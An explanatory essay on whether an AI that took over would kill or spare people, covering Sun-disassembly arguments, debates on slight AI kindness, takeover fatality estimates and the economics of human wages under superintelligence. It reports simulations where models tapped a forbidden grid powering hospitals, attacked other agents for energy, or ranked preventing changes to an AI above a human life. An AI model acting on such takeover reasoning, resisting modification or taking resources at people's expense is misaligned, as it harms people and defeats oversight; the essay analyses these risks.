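Her argument starts from work by the physicist Seth Lloyd on the best one-kilogram, one-litre computer that physics would allow. The maximum number of calculations it can do per second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is locked up in its mass, according to Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². A similar limit applies to its memory. The computer doesn't have to use up this energy as it works, because a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle run on very little power. An AI with such machines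 would mainly be short of matter to build them from, and the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years.

The Sun's mass, about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, is equivalent to 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules of energy. At its present output, the Sun would take nearly 15 trillion years to give off that much, but it has only about 5 billion years left. A Dyson swarm that caught all the Sun's light for those 5 billion years would collect about 1/3,000 of the energy in its mass.

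Taylor thinks AIs would produce the same result whether they competed or cooperated. Competing AIs would each want more machines than their rivals. Cooperating AIs would want computing power to develop technology and reach other stars sooner, and could later turn the machines into something else if they changed their minds. One commenter added that letting the Sun burn, by contrast, can't be reversed.

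Other commenters doubted that the engineering was feasible. One estimated that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. To finish in 10,000 years, the AI would need roughly 2,000 times the Sun's present power, less whatever it could draw from the heat already inside the Sun. Others replied that fusing hydrogen releases far more energy than lifting it out of the Sun takes, so material already removed could power the rest of the work. Getting rid of the waste heat might still slow the work. Taylor describes her account of the methods as mostly speculation.

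If she is right, a gap in a Dyson swarm wouldn't preserve daylight for long, because the Sun behind it would be gone. A caring AI could leave the Sun alone and give up most of the matter nearby, or it could light the Earth artificially with about as much power as the planet receives now, but an indifferent AI would do neither.

But the AI would need a strong reason to go to such lengths. One critic of the essay guessed that leaving the Sun in place would delay expansion to other stars by a few years at most. An AI would care about that delay only if it wanted to reach the most distant stars it could, and the critic saw no reason to be confident that the first AI to take over would want this. Taylor's argument therefore supports the second premise, that the AI would have another use for the Sun, only for an AI that already satisfies the first premise.

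### How much the argument covers

The argument is valid for a fully indifferent AI that has open-ended goals and can easily take what it wants. However large the solar system is, such an AI leaves people none of its resources unless they can give it a reason to leave them some, for instance by selling it something it can't get more cheaply elsewhere. The argument includes no estimate of how likely such an AI is.

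A commenter on Yudkowsky's post separated three claims: that people will build superintelligence, that it won't value them for their own sake, and that it will kill them. The post argues that the third follows from the second. Yudkowsky also believes the second, but calls the case for it "a different and longer argument". *The Problem*, by contrast, describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Supporting that forecast requires showing what goals those methods would produce.

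Soares stated at the start of his essay that it was about a truly indifferent AI. Shulman worried that readers would still conclude that superintelligence would almost certainly kill them, which he thinks is false. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than 99. He considers it possible that an AI wouldn't care about people at all and would kill them for their resources, but thinks they are more likely to die because of a war between AIs, a violent takeover by weaker AIs, or an AI preference that conflicts with human survival. Soares told Christiano that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. He doubted that this would help the people alive at the time, because the AI might prefer to replace them with an improved version.

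## The view that a slight concern for people would be enough

An indifferent AI would refuse people even a negligible share of its resources, because it would get nothing in return. That changes if the AI cares about people at all. In the earlier example, an AI that had the Sun's whole output lost 0.00000000045 by leaving the Earth its sunlight, on a scale where doubling its resources was worth 0.69. If it valued a habitable Earth at 0.000000001 on that scale, more than twice what it lost, it would let the Earth keep its sunlight.

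"Slight concern" here means caring about human welfare just enough to devote a tiny fraction of the AI's resources to it, such as a millionth or a trillionth. Paul Christiano thinks an AI that had taken power from people could easily care that much. He argued about this at length with Nate Soares in 2023. Christiano also said people should try hard to avoid a takeover, since it might kill billions for other reasons.

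### The argument from human kindness

Christiano starts with humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has been able to study. People kill cows for food, but many would also like cows to get what cows want, and few would kill one for no reason. He thinks humanity spends far more than a millionth of its resources protecting what weaker creatures want. He is probably right, since a millionth of world output is about $120 million a year, roughly the budget of one large animal charity.

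He thought Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about 90 percent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this. Anyone that confident needs a reason to expect AIs to be at least a million times less kind than the only available example.

He also argues that training will probably give an AI a jumble of preferences, like the one humans have. The more preferences it has, the more likely one of them favours weaker creatures. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about open-ended goals, and the same doubt applies here, since the goals may not be independent. But the concern could be very weak. A goal that got only a ten-thousandth of the AI's resources would still get 100 million times as much as one that got a trillionth.

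Training would also put almost no pressure on an AI to lose such a small concern, because an AI that spent a trillionth of its effort on kindness would do its work practically as well as one that spent none. For the same reason, training wouldn't reward the concern either. Christiano concludes that whether an AI had it would depend on accidents of how minds form, and that nobody knows enough about those to be confident it would be absent.

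One worry is that people who expect AIs to be kind are mistaking a human quirk for a universal trait, like someone who expects AIs to enjoy ice cream. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind to it, so the question doesn't depend on a human quirk.

In a more detailed objection, which Christiano summarises, Yudkowsky argues that about ten accidents of history made humans kind. For example, they needed to trade favours, they used empathy to predict one another, and they weren't clever enough to keep exact track of who was related to whom. He thinks other evolved species probably wouldn't share these accidents, and AIs almost certainly wouldn't. Christiano replies that if ten unremarkable causes each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have their own causes of kindness. An AI, for example, learns by imitating people,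 who are somewhat kind, and its developers reward it for treating people well. He would accept a probability of 50 percent or somewhat lower that an AI ends up kind, but he finds a figure near zero absurd.

The objection Christiano takes most seriously is that prolonged training might remove any kindness that served no purpose. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before people became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano answers that training would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse in training. He concedes that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a real handicap would eventually lose it.

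### Soares's replies

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubts that it would choose that way. It might grant every wish, in which case only the people who wished most carefully would survive. It could go by what people say they want, what their choices suggest they want, or what they would want after long reflection, and these can differ greatly. He also asks whether satisfying a baby's preferences would include letting the baby grow up.

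He also thinks that even a cheap option can be rejected if something better costs the same. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Likewise, an AI might find that the resources people need could support something similar to people that it liked more.

Soares doubts that humans are an example of the kindness that Christiano's argument needs. He thinks human kindness comes mixed with a wish to improve the recipient. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it asked for.

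In response to the points about misguided help and reshaping, Christiano argued that most people who saw that a weaker species hated their help would try a different kind of help. He added that respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own life, which doesn't require working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares replied that the harm might come gradually. People could agree to each of a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with a foolish philosophy might commit to it for life if given the power. A commenter answered that anyone afraid of harming aliens by helping them could just leave them alone.

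Christiano says less about the $5, and the best answer to it seems to depend on exactly what the AI cares about. If it wants there to be happy, roughly human creatures, it could replace the present ones with others that need fewer resources to keep happy. If it cares about the particular people who exist, replacing them would defeat the purpose. Human affection is often for particular people. Parents, for example, don't want to exchange their children for better ones.

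Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects this second kind of concern to fade with reflection. He thinks it more likely than not that, after enough thought, he would stop giving special weight to beings just because they already exist. An AI might come to prefer some exaggerated ideal of a person to any actual person. Christiano doesn't believe that thinking for longer would make humans lose 99 percent of their concern for existing creatures. Neither can test this, and a superintelligence would have far more time to reflect than any human has had.

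Soares said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. Christiano accepted that the amount of concern matters. At a trillionth, an AI might store scans of people's brains and let their bodies die, but at a billionth he didn't think anyone would have to die. Similarly, a trillionth of the Sun's output is more than enough to run every human body but too little to light the Earth, while a billionth is enough for both.

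### How present models weigh people against AIs

If Christiano is right that training on human writing could make an AI slightly kind, current language models might show signs of it. Researchers have tested this by asking models to choose between outcomes and by putting them in simulations where resources are scarce.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, chosen so that the formula

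P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ turns the difference into a probability, which is one half if the two averages are equal. The fit was better for larger models, so their choices came closer to following a single consistent ranking.

The researchers fitted a curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the value of *N* units of each good, then used the amounts at which two goods had equal value to get an exchange rate between them. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

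The second result suggests selfishness, but a selfish AI can still care about people. Someone who values their own life above a stranger's may still care a great deal about the stranger. Christiano's argument requires only that an AI give people's welfare some tiny weight, and GPT-4o gave it much more than that in these choices.

The exchange rates also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on similar choices, presented either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed across settings, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did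 so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

A model may also prefer an outcome without doing anything to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prize was an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving a certain number of people of a given nationality. Judges who couldn't see the prizes favoured the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, about what would be expected if the prize made no difference. Urging the models to try hard gave the better piece of work 76.8 percent of the time. But the models did produce worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences of winning had some effect.

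In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and colleagues put five small models in a simulated economy where they spent energy on every token (a piece of a word) they generated. The amount per token rose with the square root of the model's size, so a model with 9 billion parameters spent one and a half times as much as one with 4 billion. The models earned energy by answering exam questions, and any that ran out shut down unless another model donated some.

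In the main experiment, agents instructed to maximise their own energy never donated. When instructed to maximise the group's total, four of the five donated, and one spent 29 percent of its actions on donations, the highest share. Some donors then ran out of energy themselves. But in a version where no agent ran out, none donated, even with the cooperative instructions. The agents seem to have donated to carry out their instructions rather than out of generosity. They also dealt only with each other, so the experiment doesn't test how they would treat people.

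*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation in which people do have something to lose. Four copies of the same model each had to keep a power supply going for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, and they were told that the grid powered hospitals and homes and that tapping it would harm people. Of the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid. The four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce, and 19.7 times when every copy began with enough power to survive without taking any.

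Of these results, the last comes closest to the question of abundance, because the Qwen agents already had enough to survive and took power from hospitals anyway. But their behaviour was easy to change. When the researchers added messages about guilt after each theft and satisfaction after each helpful act, along with a memory of past thefts, the average in the scarce condition fell from 31.3 to 3.9. So the original result may be due more to how the model handled its instructions than to any settled disregard for people.

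*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conflicts that unfold over several steps. In 47 of its 150 scenarios, the AI's task competed with human welfare for a limited resource. In one, the AI had orders to give industry priority for electricity while homes faced life-threatening power failures. GPT-5 put people first in 74 percent of these 47 scenarios when it had only text and in 81 percent when it also had video. GPT-4o mini did so in 40 percent. A version of GPT-5 judged the responses, and it might have favoured its own way of reasoning.

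In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The percentages match five attacks in six trials and one in six, so the samples were probably tiny.

Such differences between models suggest that developers have a good deal of influence over how an AI treats others when resources are short. They provide very little evidence about a superintelligence, because most of the models in the simulations are well behind the best current ones, and all of them were answering prompts that told them what to care about. The tests also measure how often a model puts people first in a serious conflict. An AI could fail every test and still care enough about people to give them a trillionth of its resources.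 To detect a concern that small, researchers would have to offer an AI a huge gain for itself along with a chance to save people by making a tiny sacrifice, and have good reason to believe that its choice was sincere.

### Motives from outside

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who would trust it more if it hadn't destroyed its makers. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI stores people and sells them to aliens a billion years later.

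An AI might also suspect that its world is a simulation, run by a more powerful civilisation to see how AIs treat weaker beings. It couldn't rule this out, and keeping people alive would be a precaution that used few of its resources.

A third possibility is what philosophers call acausal trade, an agreement with a civilisation too far away to contact. Two parties who can never exchange a message might still cooperate if each can predict what the other will do. A distant civilisation that kept control of its own AI could use some of its resources for things that other AIs want, on condition that those AIs spare the people who made them. An AI here might predict this and spare us to get what it wants there.

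Habryka finds this kind of argument stronger than the one from kindness, but points out that it is partly circular. Humans can make such deals only if some of them, somewhere, end up controlling enough resources to have something to offer. The less likely people are to build AI safely, the less they have to bargain with.

These motives might not protect people alive today, either. A buyer might accept a brain scan or a genetic record, which takes far fewer resources to keep than a living person. Somebody could also pay an AI to harm people as a threat to others who care about them.

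### Putting numbers on it

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research combines these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that AIs with goals their developers never intended have already taken effectively all power. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own concern or from outside. Keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so a small motive could be enough.

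He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20 percent. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay to its plans mattered more to it than people did. It might be racing other AIs. Or it might simply never get round to helping, since people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their other work. Someone who would happily give a stranger $77 may never do it, for the same reason. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then

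0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 percent. Greenblatt raises this slightly because he sees a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth over a thousandth of the AI's resources, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of deaths on a very large scale | Chance of extinction |
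|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction column adds up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. Expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50 percent of humanity. He counts drastic changes to people without their informed consent as deaths, so this figure would include the warped survivors that Soares imagines.

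The result depends almost entirely on the first guess, the chance that a small motive exists. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes used the same reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. About 1 percent of that was for the AI's own concern, because the commenter thought developers who could make an AI truly care about people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Most of the rest was for outside motives. The commenter doubted even those, because aliens would have to regret the loss of humans so specifically that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for it. Replacing 85 percent with 12 lowers the chance that a motive exists and is enough from 68 percent to about 10.

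Christiano could reply that slight concern might arise by accident, in an AI whose developers had failed at everything they tried to do. Human kindness also evolved without anyone intending it. Someone who accepts this argument will find 1 percent much too low, but the argument falls far short of justifying a confident 85 percent.

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI on LessWrong, disagrees with the distribution of outcomes in Greenblatt's forecast and expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He argues that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin compares this with air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal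 ones kill everyone on board.

He gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant under its total control, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects 89 percent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent to die.

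The 89 percent follows from his other figures if all of the 29 and 8 percent are takeovers, none of the 63 percent are, and about half of humanity dies in the middle case. Those assumptions exclude an AI that takes power and spares nearly everyone, an outcome Christiano considers plausible. Levin's reasons make the middle case less likely, but they don't explain why a takeover with few deaths should be so rare. Disasters also sometimes kill a middling share of a population, as the Black Death did when it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people.

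All of these numbers are personal judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and very speculative. He and Levin both think that moderate disagreement about the figures shouldn't much change what people do.

### Living well on a fixed share

Even if slight concern is enough to keep people alive, they may get very little else. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that this is a likely future, with people living as well as anyone can on a tiny, permanently fixed share of resources.

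He expects their lives to be good because a superintelligence would have no use for them. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, and cruelty is a side effect of getting it cheaply. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason to treat them badly. Once it had decided to keep them, it could also run their affairs expertly, and the resources this took would be small enough to come out of their own share. They would live comfortably and have AI services, but their share would not grow with the total.

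The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85 percent gave an example of an AI that would spare people but give them little else. Suppose it counts killing a person as −1, letting people have a star as +10, and using a star for itself as +1,000. Killing all 8 billion people would count as −8 billion, which is as bad for the AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them. But each star it gave them beyond what they needed to survive would leave it 990 worse off, so it would give them no more than that.

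The example suggests that a wide range of values leads to Nesov's outcome, because how much an AI dislikes killing people is separate from how much it wants them to have. One commenter on the essay called the balance very fragile, saying that people would go extinct if the AI valued them a little less and that it would share real power with them if it valued them a little more. But if the AI cared a million times less about each death, killing everyone would still count as −8,000, and it would still give up a star to prevent that. It wouldn't hand over more stars until it valued people's use of them a hundred times more.

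A fixed share could still be enormous by present standards. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars. But people with so small a share couldn't grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. After the stars have burned out, people's smaller share would also support fewer minds, or support them for less time.

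The people now alive might not benefit from any of this. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later, when it was more convenient, from genetic data and internet archives. AIs pretending to be humans would raise the first children. He says this would preserve "the future of humanity". It might satisfy an AI with a slight concern for humanity as a whole, but it wouldn't satisfy one with a slight concern for each living person.

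Nesov thinks it would be a bad bargain to accept a small share of the universe in return for advanced AI within ten years, because humanity could instead wait 1,000 years, learn how to build AI that shared its aims, and then claim far more. Most people alive today would be dead long before then, so he thinks the main remaining reason to hurry is what AI could do for their health and lifespan.

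## The view that scarce compute keeps human work valuable

People wouldn't need an AI to care about them if they had something to sell that it, or its owners, wanted to buy. Most people sell their work. A superintelligence could do nearly every job better, but some economists argue that there will still be work for people, including jobs AI could do better, if compute always has a more valuable use than replacing them.

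Yudkowsky and Soares reason that an indifferent AI would take people's resources because it would always have another use for them. This view uses similar reasoning to argue that the AI would instead leave people their jobs, since it could always use its compute for something else.

### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even one that is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reissued with clarifications in 2026. He uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from his deals.

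Smith's example for AI is a doctor's appointment. In an hour, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of care. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering to get $1,000 worth of care, so its owner does better to use it for engineering and leave the appointment to the human.

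Smith doesn't give a figure for the doctor's engineering, but suppose she could do $50 worth in an hour. She then gives up 25 cents of engineering for each dollar of care she provides, while the AI gives up $2. The AI is five times as good as she is at medicine but 40 times as good at engineering, so she has the comparative advantage in medicine. Even someone who is worse at everything normally has a comparative advantage in something.

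The venture capitalist needs a secretary because there is only one of him. AI would need people for the same reason only if something limited the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. Smith thinks compute is such a limit, since AI can't run without it and human brains and muscles don't use any. He claims that good jobs are possible even if AI is better at everything, provided such a limit exists, and complains that many readers took this as a promise of good jobs for everyone.

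Dividing up the work also takes effort. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, some of which AI can carry out in a row without human help. It shows that comparative advantage can then be a poor guide to who should do what. For instance, a firm might let AI do a step that suits a person, because handing the work over and back would cost more than it saved.

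The writer Dror Poleg makes a similar argument about energy in *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*. He expects superhuman software to be so useful for work such as missile defence and vaccine development that nobody would waste it on sorting emails. He even expects people to take back tasks that software does now. He argues that any extra energy might give someone an advantage in finance or war, so even the small amount that older programs would presumably need to sort emails would be too valuable to use on something people can do themselves.

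This version is weakened by the fact that people use energy too. A body that runs on 100 watts day and night and works 40 hours a week uses 420 watt-hours for each hour of work, before counting the energy it takes to grow the food. A computer as efficient as a human brain would use 20 watt-hours. If computers became that efficient, scarce energy would be a reason to replace people. Poleg's argument works better if somebody is going to feed people anyway, because working adds little to the energy they use, but then their work isn't what keeps them alive.

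### How much people could earn

Comparative advantage helps show which jobs people should do, but it doesn't show what those jobs would pay. In Smith's example, the doctor provides a fifth as much care as one unit of compute. Nobody would pay her more than the price of 0.2 units, because they could get the same care by renting that much compute. They also wouldn't pay more than the $200 her care is worth to them.

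| Price of a unit of compute | Value of the compute she saves | Most she could earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $250 | $50 | $50 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

At a price of $2,000, she could earn as much as $400 if patients grew richer and valued her care more. At $50, she could earn no more than $10 however rich they were, unless they wanted a human doctor. At $1, a full year's work would bring in about $400. Her comparative advantage is in medicine in every row, but the most she could earn falls with the price, so Smith's argument for good pay depends on compute staying expensive.

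Smith thinks this objection confuses the cost of making compute with its opportunity cost. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. He concludes that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit. If average incomes reached $10 million a year, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

He is right that comparative advantage never disappears. But the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that people still find for it, rather than the most valuable. If there is only enough $2,000 engineering work for a million units of compute, the owner of the next unit must use it for something else. If the best remaining use is worth $50, competition will bring the price of every unit down to about $50. Total spending on compute can keep rising while the price of each unit falls. A patient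 who would pay $2,000 for an appointment has no reason to when an AI offers the same care for $50.

A limited supply alone does not keep compute expensive. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a fixed stock of compute earns its owners a lasting premium only if people want to run more on the chips than the chips can handle. An Econlib article defends human work on the same grounds as Smith, but accepts that wages would fall if compute became cheap enough.

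Smith's evidence that compute will stay scarce is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He points out that energy prices haven't risen like this, so something other than energy must be holding back the supply of chips. But if a factory costs twice as much and produces ten times as much computing power, each unit becomes cheaper.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that human pay will depend on how easy it is to measure the results of the work. Pay would fall towards the cost of compute where results are easy to measure, and rise with the productivity of the whole economy where they are very hard to measure, as in decisions under deep uncertainty. But workers in hard-to-measure jobs could lose this premium as soon as somebody found a way to measure their results.

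### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to pay across a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo makes five main assumptions:

1. AI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of compute.
2. The amount of compute is limited at any given time but grows without bound.
3. Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output.
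4. Doubling all the inputs doubles output.
5. Only compute and human skill are scarce.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production is probably an example. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it. Hospitality and the arts may be examples. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people.

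This is compatible with comparative advantage, even though that principle might suggest that AI should make the bread and people the wine. Restrepo points out that if AI made more and more bread while people made a fixed amount of wine, the economy would have plenty of bread and hardly any wine. It would be better to use some of the compute for wine. Similarly, when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country often makes both goods and effectively sets their prices.

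If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *C* is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whose skills would take *h* units to reproduce earns *A* × *h*. This is the doctor's 0.2 units again, multiplied by the price of compute. People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute that would replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their jobs.

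Labour's share of income is *C* / (*Q* + *C*), which approaches zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. With 8 billion people and the higher estimate for the brain, labour's share would be about one part in 10²⁶.

A tiny share of an enormous total can still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that average pay would not fall below its level before AI. Suppose a group of workers with a typical mix of skills left the AI economy to set up a zone without it. They could work as people did before AI and produce as much per person. In competitive markets, no such move can increase total output, so the workers must have been adding, and earning, at least as much in the AI economy as they would in the zone.

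That is an average, and some people would lose. People with rare skills earn a premium that disappears once AI can supply the same skills. If compute is the main limit on automation, AI takes over gradually and total wages rise throughout, but if compute is plentiful and further automation depends on better algorithms, pay can drop suddenly. Smith now refers readers to a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

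In Restrepo's main model, the price of compute falls as compute grows, then levels off above zero. This contradicts Smith's claim that the price would rise without limit. But Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does research, so technology keeps improving and each unit of compute produces more. His equations then imply that pay rises with technology, although labour's share of income still falls to zero. This version supports Smith's optimism about pay much better than Smith's own argument does.

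Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumptions by supposing that machines can never do some essential physical work. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income. If machines can do the work but need a great deal of compute for it, the share doesn't last. In one of his examples, labour's share falls to half after about 12 years, when AI can do all the mental work, and to zero after about 92, when there is enough compute for the physical work too. So labour keeps a permanent share only if machines can never do some essential work. That is hard to believe of anything the human body can do, since the body is itself a physical system.

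A person may also save more compute than tests of their own abilities suggest. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe an economy of coders, writers and coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both coding and writing, and each would earn only 0.70 working alone, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI. In a team each earns 2.41, because they help everyone else work together. But the example has no AI in it, and these wages are partly a premium for scarce skills. Imas and colleagues point out that an AI's skills earn no such premium when firms can copy them for the cost of the compute.

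### A fixed resource that people also need

Matthew Barnett drops the assumption that only compute and human skill are scarce. In a 2025 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, he argues that people could have a comparative advantage in something and still earn too little to eat. He uses the production function

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (people and AIs together), *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other essential resource that nobody can make more of. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is *aY* / *L*.

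If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. Eden and Kuruc's figure for natural resources, just under 5 percent of world income, suggests a *c* of about 0.05. A thousandfold increase in labour and capital would then reduce wages by only 29 percent, and a billionfold increase by 65 percent. A less than threefold increase in productivity from better technology would make up for even the second loss.

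On those figures, Barnett's argument looks weak. It is much stronger if we ask how much land a worker's pay could rent. The rent on a unit of land is *cY* / *W*, so the wage divided by the rent is

*aW* / *cL*

The amount of land an hour's pay can rent doesn't depend on technology or capital. If AI makes the workforce a thousand times larger, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land. A worker could live on the smaller plot only if it grew a thousand times as much food per acre. The same would be true of energy if its supply were fixed.

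Barnett compares this with the world before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farming improved and wages stayed near subsistence. Innovation later outpaced population growth, and wages rose. He thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to raise wages again for many years, but he doubts this could last, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. If productivity grew just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

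In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved, labour became scarcer, and pay recovered. If AIs can do all the work, human deaths would no longer make labour scarce. The lowest sustainable wage would then be the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could also have income from investments, government support and charity.

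Barnett's argument differs from Restrepo's in assuming a fixed resource. Restrepo's zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to bid against machines for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument about average pay fails if the supply of land and energy is fixed. But he expects AI to increase that supply, and he notes that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. This is compatible with Barnett's result, since a farmer who owned land could become rich from rent while a labourer who owned none couldn't afford food.

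### What happened to horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. Economists are still debating this. Edwards (2026) sums up a recent Goldman Sachs paper on the risk of a "job apocalypse" by saying people should be concerned, but not too much.

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 it was about 3 million. Horses must have had a comparative advantage over tractors in something, and the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why that wasn't enough to keep them in work.

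Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of hauling if the horse does it and 10 if the tractor does, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who is going to keep both anyway should let the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But comparative advantage doesn't show that the horse is worth keeping. If the extra hauling earns $2 and keeping the horse costs $3 a day, the farmer would be better off without it.

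Farmers replaced their horses even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Horses also needed stables, a good deal of attention from people, and land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a farm horse needed about three acres of crops a year. Growing feed for horses and mules took 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. As in Barnett's argument, the land had another use that was worth more than the animals' work.

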